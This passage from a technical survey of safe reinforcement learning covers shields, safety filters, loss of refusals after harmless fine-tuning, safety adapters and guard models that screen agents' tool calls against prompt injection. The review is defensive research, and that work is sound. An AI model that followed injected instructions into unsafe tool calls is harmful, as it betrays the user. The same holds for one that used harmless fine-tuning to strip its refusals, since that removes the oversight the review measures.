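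The bound also depends on past errors remaining a reliable guide to later ones. A constant hidden parameter helps, but it doesn't make the steps of an episode interchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Errors could be rare overall and still cluster near walls, where they do the most harm. If friction changed halfway through an episode, old errors would give the wrong margin and the 2% failure rate would no longer hold. If the dynamics were unlike anything in the training data, large errors could widen the margin until few actions passed, which would raise $\bar\epsilon$ and could make the bound too weak to be useful.

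Unlike the train's shield, which starts cautiously, this one runs without the margin for the first 100 steps of each episode while it collects prediction errors. This is also when it has the least data about the new dynamics.

The tests used two simulated robots in four Safety Gymnasium tasks. During training, the hidden parameters varied between 0.25 and 1.75 times their normal values. The hardest tests used parameters outside this range and added more obstacles. The shield was combined with a training bonus for actions expected to lead to few safety violations. Together they consistently balanced return and violations better than the rival methods, even though the rivals received the true hidden parameters.

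The shield's contribution to this is less clear. In runs using a version of PPO that penalises violations, adding the shield to the bonus lowered the violation rate in only two of eight tests when the shield sampled 10 actions, and in five of eight when it sampled 20. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When the car-like robot had to reach a goal, violations occurred on 3.4% to 3.8% of steps however many actions the shield sampled. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear pattern to random sampling and to large prediction errors, which can give unsafe actions a good score.

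### Learning the probabilities of a known map

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. On an icy grid, for instance, the designer would know that the robot can slip sideways, but the shield would have to learn how often it does.

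The shield counts the outcomes of each action and uses the counts to estimate a range for each outcome's probability. It then calculates the risk of a violation within the next 100 steps, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities in each range, and an *optimistic* one uses the best. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it. When no action meets the limit, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

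A shield that starts out robust can permanently block a safe action, because it treats unexplored actions like dangerous ones. Suppose an action has a 1% risk of a violation and the limit is 5%. If each estimated range for the risk may be wrong with a probability of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, requires about 2,400 trials before the upper end of the range falls below the limit. Blocking the action prevents these trials, and running them would cause about 24 violations.

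Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they confined this exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Their solution lets the shield keep learning, but no guarantee can cover training because some steps are unprotected.

The guarantee also depends on the estimator. Ranges based on Hoeffding's inequality contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, 90% in the tests. That confidence covers only one set of ranges, because the method does not divide the permitted error among successive updates as the train's safety budget does. The default estimator needs less data but has no guarantee after any finite number of trials. Both estimates would converge to the true probabilities if the agent tried every action often enough.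 However, if the designer's map omitted a possible slip, the shield would treat it as impossible, and even the 90% guarantee would fail.

To measure the effect of not knowing the probabilities in advance, Brorholt and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with an *oracle* shield, which had the true probabilities from the start. In most of the environments, the two led to about the same number of violations during training. The final policies differed most in a test where an agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

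| Agent in the gravity test | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield, default settings | 8.27 | 3.9% |

With the adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe as with the oracle but earned less than half the reward, partly because the policy must relearn whenever the shield changes. When the shield was first updated, after 1,000 episodes, rewards dropped in three environments because the policy could no longer take actions it had relied on.

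Robust estimates did not always make the agent safer. In a test where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and its frequent visits narrowed the ranges along that route. Better routes still had wide ranges, so the robust shield estimated a higher risk for them and kept the agent on the mediocre one.

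Lookahead length can matter even more than the estimates. In an environment with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, shields with a lookahead of up to 75 steps let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none at a lookahead of 100 steps.

### Masking unsafe actions as tasks arrive

The previous designs protect an agent within a task or an episode. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) considers a physical robot that faces a sequence of tasks and keeps improving its starting policy. A mask over the learned policy makes unsafe actions very unlikely at every stage, including while the robot is still learning.

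A second component chooses the policy's starting weights for the next task. It treats this choice as a separate reinforcement learning problem, with the current task as the state and the chosen weights as the action. It can reuse old experience, so it needs fewer new trials on the robot. The paper tests the combination on a frozen-lake grid, a swinging two-link arm and two simulated running robots, and compares it with three other approaches to safe or online meta-learning.

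"All-time safety" here means that the protection applies at every step, which is weaker than a guarantee that no violation will ever happen. If the mask leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an unsafe action at each step, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. Keeping it below 1% over 10,000 steps would require a chance of about one in a million per step.

The mask must correctly identify unsafe actions in each new task. If a change of surface makes a harmless action dangerous and the mask doesn't block it, the policy can choose that action at its full probability, and the safety guarantee fails. The choice of starting weights separately assumes that the next task depends only on the current one. If that is wrong, the robot may start each task with poorly chosen weights and learn more slowly, but a correct mask would still suppress the unsafe actions.

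## Retraining a safe policy compared with keeping safety outside it

The main argument for a separate protective module is that safe behaviour stored in a policy's trainable weights can disappear when learning changes those weights. Recent experiments with grid worlds and language models confirm that this happens. They have also produced methods for keeping or restoring safety inside the weights, which are alternatives to a separate module.

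### Forgetting the holes in a frozen lake

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) trained agents on one grid-world task, updated them on a second, and then checked whether they were still safe on the first. In the Frozen Lake environment, the agent crosses ice to reach a goal and must avoid holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. In each environment, the second task puts the holes or apples in different places.

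The researchers tested ordinary fine-tuning with PPO, which simply continues training on the new task. They also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard defence against forgetting that adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on weight $i$, so changing a more important weight adds a larger penalty. A large enough reward on the new task can still outweigh the penalty.

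The table also includes SafeAdapt, the researchers' own method. A *critical state* is one in which at least one action is unsafe. Before the update, every agent chose a safe action in every critical state of the first task. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

| Test | Update method | Critical states with a safe choice, first task | Safe runs, first task | Return, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
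| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on the small lake, the agent still chose safely in 88% of critical states, but only 10% of runs were safe, because one wrong choice along its route is enough to put it in a hole. EWC reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it. The researchers tested only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, perhaps with worse performance on the new task.

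The agent forgot much less in Poisoned Apple, where its remaining unsafe choices were in states it never reached in its runs. One likely reason is that its input includes the apples' positions, so the same rule works on both tasks, and the second task still penalises poisoned apples. In Frozen Lake, the input contains only the agent's position and a task label. The network must therefore store the holes' positions in its weights, and training on the second lake doesn't reinforce what it learned about the first.

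Frozen Lake is also a limited test of keeping safety outside the policy, because the holes move and a frozen safety module that had memorised the first lake would have no advantage on the second.

### Confining updates to a certified region

SafeAdapt keeps safety in the policy's weights but limits how far each weight can move. The designer first supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In Frozen Lake, for example, moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. An algorithm uses this rule to list every critical state and its safe actions.

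The algorithm then looks for the largest box around the original weights $\theta$ within which every policy chooses safely. Weight $i$ may move by at most $\alpha_i$ in either direction, and the algorithm solves

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0} \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{|\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \alpha_i}\; \min_s \sum_{a \text{ safe in } s} \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{1+M},$$

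where $s$ ranges over the critical states and $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any of them.

Suppose a state has two safe actions and one unsafe action, so the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions have a combined probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe action has less than 1/3, so the agent's most probable action is safe. A simple majority would not guarantee this. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61, but the most probable action is unsafe.

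The algorithm cannot test every policy in the box individually, so it passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. If a weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, their product is between 0.8 and 1.2. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives limits on the output of every policy in the box.

The agent can then learn the new task with PPO, and the algorithm clips each weight back into its permitted range after every update. If a weight started at 0.5 and may move by 0.02, an update that would take it to 0.56 takes it only to 0.52. Anisimov and colleagues prove that the agent's most probable action remains safe in every critical state of the first task throughout training.

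This guarantee is stronger than EWC's, and it needs no module to check actions while the agent runs. But it covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the second lake's holes while learning to cross it. If the tasks shared their hazards, dynamics and inputs, the certificate would also cover the agent's preferred actions on the new task, but not the random actions it takes to explore.

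The method also needs a finite list of states and actions, and the largest test had only 64 cells. The box may not contain a good policy for the new task. On the 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt reached the second goal in 88% of runs, while the other two methods always reached it. The calculated ranges tend to widen with every layer, so a larger network may get a very small box. The certificate preserves safety but not skill. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's return on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as under ordinary fine-tuning.

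The labels that SafeAdapt requires could instead define a mask, which would also protect the agent during random exploration. Anisimov and colleagues object that such a shield may hide a policy's forgetting. If the shield then fails or someone removes it, the policy may no longer avoid the holes. A certified policy would remain safe on the old task without the shield, so a designer might reasonably use both.

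### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Language models show the same weakness on a much larger scale. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned general skills, and other people then fine-tune it for their own purposes. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that still produce harmful answers.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems contain nothing harmful, but training on them raised the model's average attack success rate by 11.58 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same dataset substantially weakened safety in two other models, though less than harmful training data did.

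One explanation is that fine-tuning breaks the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the model's internal representation of safety survives, but changes in its later layers stop that representation from controlling the answer. If this is right, a small repair might restore refusals without reteaching the model what is harmful.

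Another option is to make safety harder to lose. Shang and colleagues started from a small teacher model whose original training text already included safer rewrites of harmful web pages. They trained a second model on its own answers to safety prompts, moving its probabilities for each next word fragment towards the teacher's. Fine-tuning the second model on GSM8K then raised its attack success rate by only 5.00 points. It also kept more of its general ability than the teacher, with an average score of 48.2% against 27.4%. Safety stored in trainable weights can therefore vary in durability, but even this model lost some of it.

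### A reusable safety adapter

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) accept that fine-tuning will weaken safety, and they restore it afterwards with a reusable *adapter*, a set of small changes to a model's weights. They make the adapter once for each model family and add it to models fine-tuned for different tasks.

They begin by creating a deliberately unsafe copy of an aligned model, using 320 harmful examples. They then freeze the copy's weights and attach a trainable change to each layer $\ell$:

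$$\Delta W_\ell = B_\ell A_\ell.$$

The matrices $B_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ are thin, so their product can change a large weight matrix with relatively few trainable numbers. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

Next, they train the adapter to make the unsafe copy behave like the aligned model again. The loss they used is

$$L = L_{\text{safe answers}} + L_{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{benign}}.$$

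The first term trains the copy to give safe answers to harmful prompts. The second compares the copy's output probabilities on those prompts with the aligned model's, and the third preserves the copy's performance on harmless prompts. The adapter therefore learns to reverse the damage that separates the two models.

Some layers contribute little to safety or interfere with other abilities. Wang and colleagues measure the average strength of each layer's activity on harmful prompts, $\mu_h$, and on benign prompts, $\mu_b$. They then score the layer by

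$$c_\ell = \max(0,\; \mu_h - \gamma\mu_b),$$

where $\gamma$ controls the penalty for activity on benign prompts. They keep the changes for the 70% of layers with the highest scores. Keeping every layer gave worse safety and accuracy, and removing many more also hurt safety.

Finally, they add the selected changes to a model that has already learned a task:

$$W_\ell^{\text{final}} = W_\ell^{\text{task}} + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell.$$

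If a weight in the task model is 0.40, the adapter's change is 0.05 and the coefficient $\alpha_\ell$ is 0.8, the final weight is 0.44. Each task model requires retuning only the coefficients, about 20 numbers for a model with 28 layers, using 64 harmful and 64 benign examples. The coefficients start at 1, and the training loss discourages large departures from that value.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models and four language tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%.

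They also compared it with three other methods on two models. SafeLoRA restricts the direction of the task update, SafeMERGE combines selected layers with a safety adapter, and SaLoRA includes a fixed safety component during fine-tuning. The attack success rates below are averaged over two benchmarks, and all results after fine-tuning are also averaged over the four tasks.

| Model version | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Task accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Task accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
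|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.4% | – | 43.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 47.5% | 90.8% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 40.6% | 90.6% | 52.2% | 87.9% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8% | 90.8% | 42.0% | 87.2% |
| SaLoRA | 36.8% | 90.9% | 46.4% | 86.5% |
| SafeGene | 33.8% | 91.0% | 32.0% | 87.1% |

The 46.4% for SaLoRA is the average of its four published task results, which do not match the published overall average of 41.2%.

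Most of SafeGene's benefit comes from reusing the adapter. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate was 49.6% after fine-tuning. The adapter lowered it to about 36.0% with every coefficient fixed at 1, and retuning the coefficients lowered it further to 34.6%. Retuning also improved accuracy on every task, by up to 0.9 points.

SafeGene reduced successful attacks according to both judging models, but the absolute safety figures depend heavily on which model judges the answers. The main results come from a small moderation model, which classified about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as successful. A different model judged a sample of 2,400 answers and classified 80 (3.3%) as successful attacks. With SafeGene, that number fell to 11.

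SafeGene has been tested only on single text prompts, so its results do not show whether it would make an agent's use of tools safer. The adapter works only with models that have a compatible architecture. The four tasks also do not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests, a possible side effect of any method that strengthens refusals.

### Guards that check tool calls

SafeGene's adapter changes the actions or answers a model is likely to produce, but cannot block them. Later fine-tuning can also change the adapter once it is merged into the weights. A *guard model* is a separate language model that evaluates another model's behaviour. For an agent that can send emails or delete files, the guard can act as a learned shield by checking each proposed tool call before it runs. The guard typically receives the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, but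 has no access to the agent's weights.

One common danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that the agent reads. A guard trained to moderate conversations may miss the resulting unsafe tool call, because a call to transfer money can look harmless unless the guard knows what the user requested. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unsafe tool calls that different guards detected. The paper's own guard, TS-Guard, was trained with reinforcement learning to judge the user's request, any link to an attack and the safety of the call.

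| Guard | Harmful user requests (AgentHarm) | Mixed attacks (ASB) | Prompt injection (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.6% | 52.3% | 97.2% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 93.9% | 89.5% |

The first two guards were built for conversations, and they missed most of the unsafe calls in the last two tests. ShieldAgent detected nearly all of the unsafe calls in AgentDojo, but it also flagged many safe ones, and only 61% of its judgements were correct, compared with 92% of TS-Guard's. TS-Guard's training data included three of ASB's ten domains but nothing from AgentHarm or AgentDojo, so its results on those two are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar settings.

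*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a stricter test with unfamiliar tools. The AgentDoG guard was trained on synthetic records of agents using about 10,000 tools. Its benchmark, ATBench, drew on a library of 2,292 tool definitions, none of which appeared in the training data. Half of the benchmark's 500 records were safe and half unsafe.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found that a version of AgentDoG judged 61.9% of ATBench records correctly, compared with 57.0% for the general model it was trained from. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 65.9%. These scores are not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a newer ATBench with 1,000 records, so the *StepGuard* scores may not come from exactly the original set of tools.

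Zheng and colleagues' own guard, StepGuard, scored 71.2%. Part of its training teaches it to judge how an agent uses a tool instead of relying on the tool's name. Each unsafe example comes with two safe alternatives that share its earlier steps. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it recognises the risk and finds a safe way to continue. A further example uses the same tools for a harmless task. However, the training generator's tools and risk types follow ATBench, which may have given StepGuard an advantage on that benchmark.

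To test unfamiliar kinds of risk more directly, Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk, harmful user instructions and prompt injection, and evaluated it on six others. It judged 74.9% of cases correctly, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources. Most of what StepGuard learned therefore transferred to new risks, although it still misjudged about a quarter of cases.

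Guards have also made attacks on running agents less successful. In tests by Mou and colleagues on AgentDojo, TS-Guard cut the attack success rate from 56.2% to 1.2% for an agent based on GPT-4o, and from 17.6% to 1.8% for one based on Qwen2.5-14B. TS-Guard's training data included records of agents based on GPT-4o and two other models, but none from Qwen2.5-14B. It still protected the Qwen agent, much as one safety filter has been reused across several robots, whereas MLIN's instinct network protected an unfamiliar policy poorly.

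The guard's response to a dangerous call also affects how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. In these tests, TS-Guard sent the agent an explanation and let it try another action. With this feedback, the GPT-4o agent completed 42.8% of its ordinary tasks under attack, compared with 20.8% when the system stopped after detecting an attack and 26.9% with no guard. An explanation can evidently help the agent return to the user's task after an attack has diverted it.

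StepGuard's results varied more between tests. Across AgentDojo and the related AgentDyn benchmark, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

The agents' weights stayed fixed in all of these tests, so the results do not show how well a guard protects an agent that is still learning. A direct test would fine-tune an agent on harmless data and measure its attack success rate with the same guard before and after. The guard's weights would not change, but the agent might start proposing kinds of unsafe calls that the guard had never encountered.

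Separation also helps only if nobody fine-tunes the guard carelessly. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data cut the refusal rate of Granite Guardian, a specialised guard model, from 85% to 0%, while Llama Guard 3 degraded only partly. The paper attributes this to some guards storing safety in a few highly specialised directions within the network, which fine-tuning can easily disrupt. A designer who adapts a guard to new tools must therefore check that it still detects the dangers it was originally trained to detect.

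None of these methods uses meta-training. TS-Guard learns by reinforcement learning, AgentDoG by imitating labelled examples, and StepGuard by both. SafeGene comes closest because it retunes a few coefficients for each task model, but its adapter learns to repair only one degraded copy. A meta-trained version would train the adapter on many fine-tuned models and adjust it according to how safe each model became after retuning.

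## What the protective module costs in task performance

Protective modules have often lowered the reward an agent earns. IR²L's instinct network reduced return slightly on Buttons, and the Q-Barrier shield reduced it by 39% on HalfCheetah. Some of the loss comes from the safety rule itself, since a robot that must go around a hazard takes longer than one allowed to cut through it. Better design can reduce the rest, which comes from flaws in the module or from how the policy learns alongside it.

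### No loss from an ideal filter

If a filter blocks an action only when safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards, the best filtered policy earns the same return as the best safe policy. It earns at least as much because every safe policy runs unchanged under the filter. It cannot earn more because the robot executes only safe actions, whatever the policy proposes, so the resulting behaviour is itself a safe policy.

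*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* turns this argument into a theorem. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without a violation. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$. A *perfect* filter returns a safe action for every proposal and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The theorem treats this filter as part of the environment. If $V^*_{\text{filtered}}$ is the highest expected discounted return in the filtered environment and $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ the highest among policies that never leave $\Omega^*$, then

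$$V^*_{\text{filtered}}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega^*.$$

The filtered environment is still a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges in such processes also converges here. The equality also holds whatever the filter substitutes for an unsafe action. Projection and switching to a fallback allow the same best return, because the best policy can propose only safe actions and never trigger the substitution.

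The theorem does not cover instinct networks because blending also changes safe actions. Suppose the robot is 0.03 units from a no-go zone, the suppression signal is 0.5 and the instinct action is −0.1. Even if the policy proposes the maximum action, 0.1, the robot does not move, although a move of 0.03 would be safe. To make that move, the policy would have to propose 0.16, which exceeds the maximum.

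The theorem assumes that the agent starts in $\Omega^*$ and that the dynamics and the filter stay constant. A shield that changes as it learns breaks the second assumption. Brorholt and colleagues' agents, for example, lost reward after the shield's first update. The theorem also covers only the return after learning has converged, not how long convergence takes.

In the paper's tests, a simulated car either drove to a goal among pillars or circled quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. Over five random seeds, the agent with this filter had no violations, and its final return matched or exceeded an unfiltered agent's. On the circling task, the filtered agent also learned much faster, probably because it spent less of its training driving into the wall. The unfiltered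 agent still had reason to avoid violations, because each one ended its episode.

### Where real filters lose return

A learned or simplified filter usually blocks some safe actions. *FAITH* gives an example with a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas. One of its comparison filters treated the humanoid as a point that can change velocity instantly. At this filter's strictest setting, about two of 4,096 runs were unsafe and the average return was 2,094. At a looser setting, about 12 runs were unsafe and the average return was 2,362. The walking policy was the same in both cases, so the stricter setting accounts for both the roughly ten fewer unsafe runs and the 11% lower return.

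A protective module can also remain too cautious because the actions it blocks produce no data that could show they are safe, as happened with Brorholt and colleagues' robust shield.

Learning can take longer even when the final return is the same. For example, evolving an instinct network and a policy together slowed MLIN's learning on a floor without hazards. A more general difficulty is that the robot executes a different action from the one the policy proposes, so the learning algorithm must assign the reward to one or the other.

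### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the robot is 0.03 units to the left of a no-go zone and earns 1 point for every 0.01 units it moves to the right. A filter reduces any larger move to 0.03 units. The algorithm trains a *critic*, here a network that estimates the return from an action, and can record the result in three ways. In the last column, the penalty is 400 times the squared difference between the proposed and executed moves.

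| Proposed move | Executed move | Crediting the proposal | Crediting the executed move | Crediting the proposal, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 earns 2 | 0.02 earns 2 | 0.02 earns 2.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 earns 3 | 0.03 earns 3 | 0.03 earns 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 earns 3 | 0.03 earns 3 | 0.05 earns 2.84 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 earns 3 | 0.03 earns 3 | 0.08 earns 2.00 |

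Crediting the proposal requires no change to the learning algorithm and is correct as long as the filter counts as part of the environment. But the critic learns the same value for proposals of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, so it gives an unsafe policy no gradient back towards the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this a flat-lining critic. The effect is strongest when the critic is accurate, because errors in a learned critic can leave some slope for the policy to follow.

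Exploration noise can push the proposals further out. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a policy that aims for 0.03 moves only about 0.010 to the right on average, because the filter shortens the large moves and leaves the small ones unchanged. If the policy aims for 0.08, the average rises to about 0.026. A noisy policy can therefore earn more reward by aiming well inside the zone and letting the filter stop it at the edge.

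Crediting the executed move gives the critic accurate data about the original environment, and those data remain valid if the designer later changes the filter. However, the critic receives no data on moves of 0.05 or 0.08. If it extends the straight line through its first two values, it will predict a return of 8 for a move of 0.08 and push the policy toward that move. The algorithm can avoid this by passing each proposal through the filter before the critic evaluates it. But proposals of 0.08 and 0.07 then both produce a move of 0.03, so the gradient through the filter is zero in that direction. The policy can still learn about movement parallel to the boundary.

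Penalizing interventions restores the missing direction for improvement, since 0.05 now scores better than 0.08, and 0.03 scores best. The designer must choose the size of the penalty, and a large one can keep a noisy policy away from a boundary that the best route follows closely.

The best choice depends on the algorithm. *On-policy* methods learn only from fresh episodes of the current policy and adjust the probability of the actions it sampled, so they should normally credit the action the policy proposed. MLIN did this with PPO. For A2C, an on-policy method that estimates the value of states rather than actions, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that the updates are identical whether the filter is counted as part of the environment or of the policy. Adding an intervention penalty improved A2C's results on three of four tasks and slightly worsened them on the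 fourth, where the shortest route passed close to obstacles.

*Off-policy* methods reuse stored experience and can learn from executed actions more easily, as Krasowski and colleagues also suggest. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered behaviour, and warns that proposed actions generally don't match the recorded transitions. That warning applies when the critic is meant to describe the original environment. If the filter is treated as a fixed part of the environment, the proposed actions do match.

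For TD3, an off-policy method whose policy outputs one definite action per state, crediting the proposed action worked better than computing gradients through the filter on three of four tasks. When both approaches included penalty terms, the gradient approach matched or beat the simpler one but needed 3 to 12 times as much computation. Crediting the proposed action and adding a modest penalty is therefore a reasonable starting point for such methods.

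### Policies that rely on correction

A policy that has learned to rely on the filter to stop it may be dangerous without the filter. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, tested this with simulated robots that had to cross a crowded arena. They wanted to remove the filter after training because it corrected all the robots together, and the time this took rose from 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots to 16.9 for twenty.

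They trained three robots among four obstacles with the filter in place, then switched it off. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision and the share of robots that reached their goals.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
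| SAC with filter distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with filter distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

SAC can assign high values to unsafe proposed actions whose consequences the filter has prevented. Implicit Q-learning, as used here, learns from executed actions and never has to evaluate an action missing from its data. The difference between 98.3% and 8.0% therefore reflects a change of algorithm as well as a change in which action is credited with the outcome.

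Neither method was safe with 16 robots, because the filter had kept dangerous close encounters out of the training data. Distillation supplies the missing examples without putting real robots in those positions. It generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, records the filter's outputs, and trains the policy to imitate them. The distilled policies reached fewer goals in the three-robot test, but even with the filter running, only 95% of robots reached their goals in these scenes.

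Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a robot can enter the safety margin, assuming it can change velocity instantly. If the robot starts outside the margin and its policy never exceeds the filter's limit on approach speed by more than $\bar\nu$, the robot enters the margin by at most $\bar\nu/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the limit tightens near an obstacle. With $\bar\nu = 0.1$ metres per second and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the bound is 5 centimetres, however long the run lasts. The robots in the table had momentum, which weakens the bound, so the evidence for their safety comes from the test results.

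### Training the policy through its filter

If the filter will stay in place, the policy can learn to work with it. *FAITH* trains a safety critic $Q_h$ to estimate the worst future harm from an action, with positive values for a violation. A second network, the filter, learns to turn the proposed action $a_p$ into an executed action $a$ by minimising

$$\lVert a - a_p \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[Q_h(s, a) + \delta\big]^+,$$

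where $\delta$ is a safety margin and the weight $\lambda$ grows during training. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic considers unsafe. If every action is unsafe, the second term favours the least harmful one. The task policy then learns with PPO from the task reward alone, while the filter corrects its actions.

In an experiment with a simulated car, run with three random seeds, training the policy through the filter more than doubled its return. The car had to circle quickly without crossing a boundary. With the complete method, the return was 19.20 and every run was safe. When the policy did not train through the filter, the return fell to 8.96 and 98.4% of runs were safe. A new policy that trained through the finished, frozen filter achieved 18.46 with no unsafe runs, so the filter could protect a different policy, at least on the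 same task.

The humanoid tests included ordinary walking and a harder version in which the robot was pushed at the start. The comparison filter treats the humanoid as a point and was run at its strictest setting.

| Controller | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simpler filter | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
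| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

While walking, the humanoid kept 97% of the unfiltered return with FAITH and 86% with the simpler filter. Part of that difference may come from training, because the simpler filter corrected a policy that had been trained without it.

After a push, FAITH was less than one percentage point safer than the simpler filter, but its return was 31% lower. When the humanoid could not both stay upright and keep out of the protected area, it fell away from the area. The safety rule was meant to protect people nearby, so a fall did not count as a violation, though it reduced the return. A designer who also wanted to protect the robot might prefer a different balance.

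The published results do not include how often the filter intervenes or how the trained policy performs without it. The unfiltered humanoid had a separately trained policy, so its 80% safety rate does not show how FAITH's policy would behave without the filter. FAITH's policy learns from task reward while the filter corrects its mistakes, so the policy could come to rely on correction, as the SAC robots did.

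### The same filter in training and competition

A filter can reduce a robot's task performance more when opponents exploit the robot's caution. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

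Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The task policy then learns the game with this filter in place, and the filter stays on during matches. Wu and colleagues extend the no-loss theorem to such games. If both players have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent that might break the safety rules.

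S2C was compared with four methods that train one policy for both safety and winning. Those policies were then given the same filter, but only for matches. Arrows in the table show the change after the filter was added. The asymmetric game has one attacker and one defender.

| Training method | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Safe games, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
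| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
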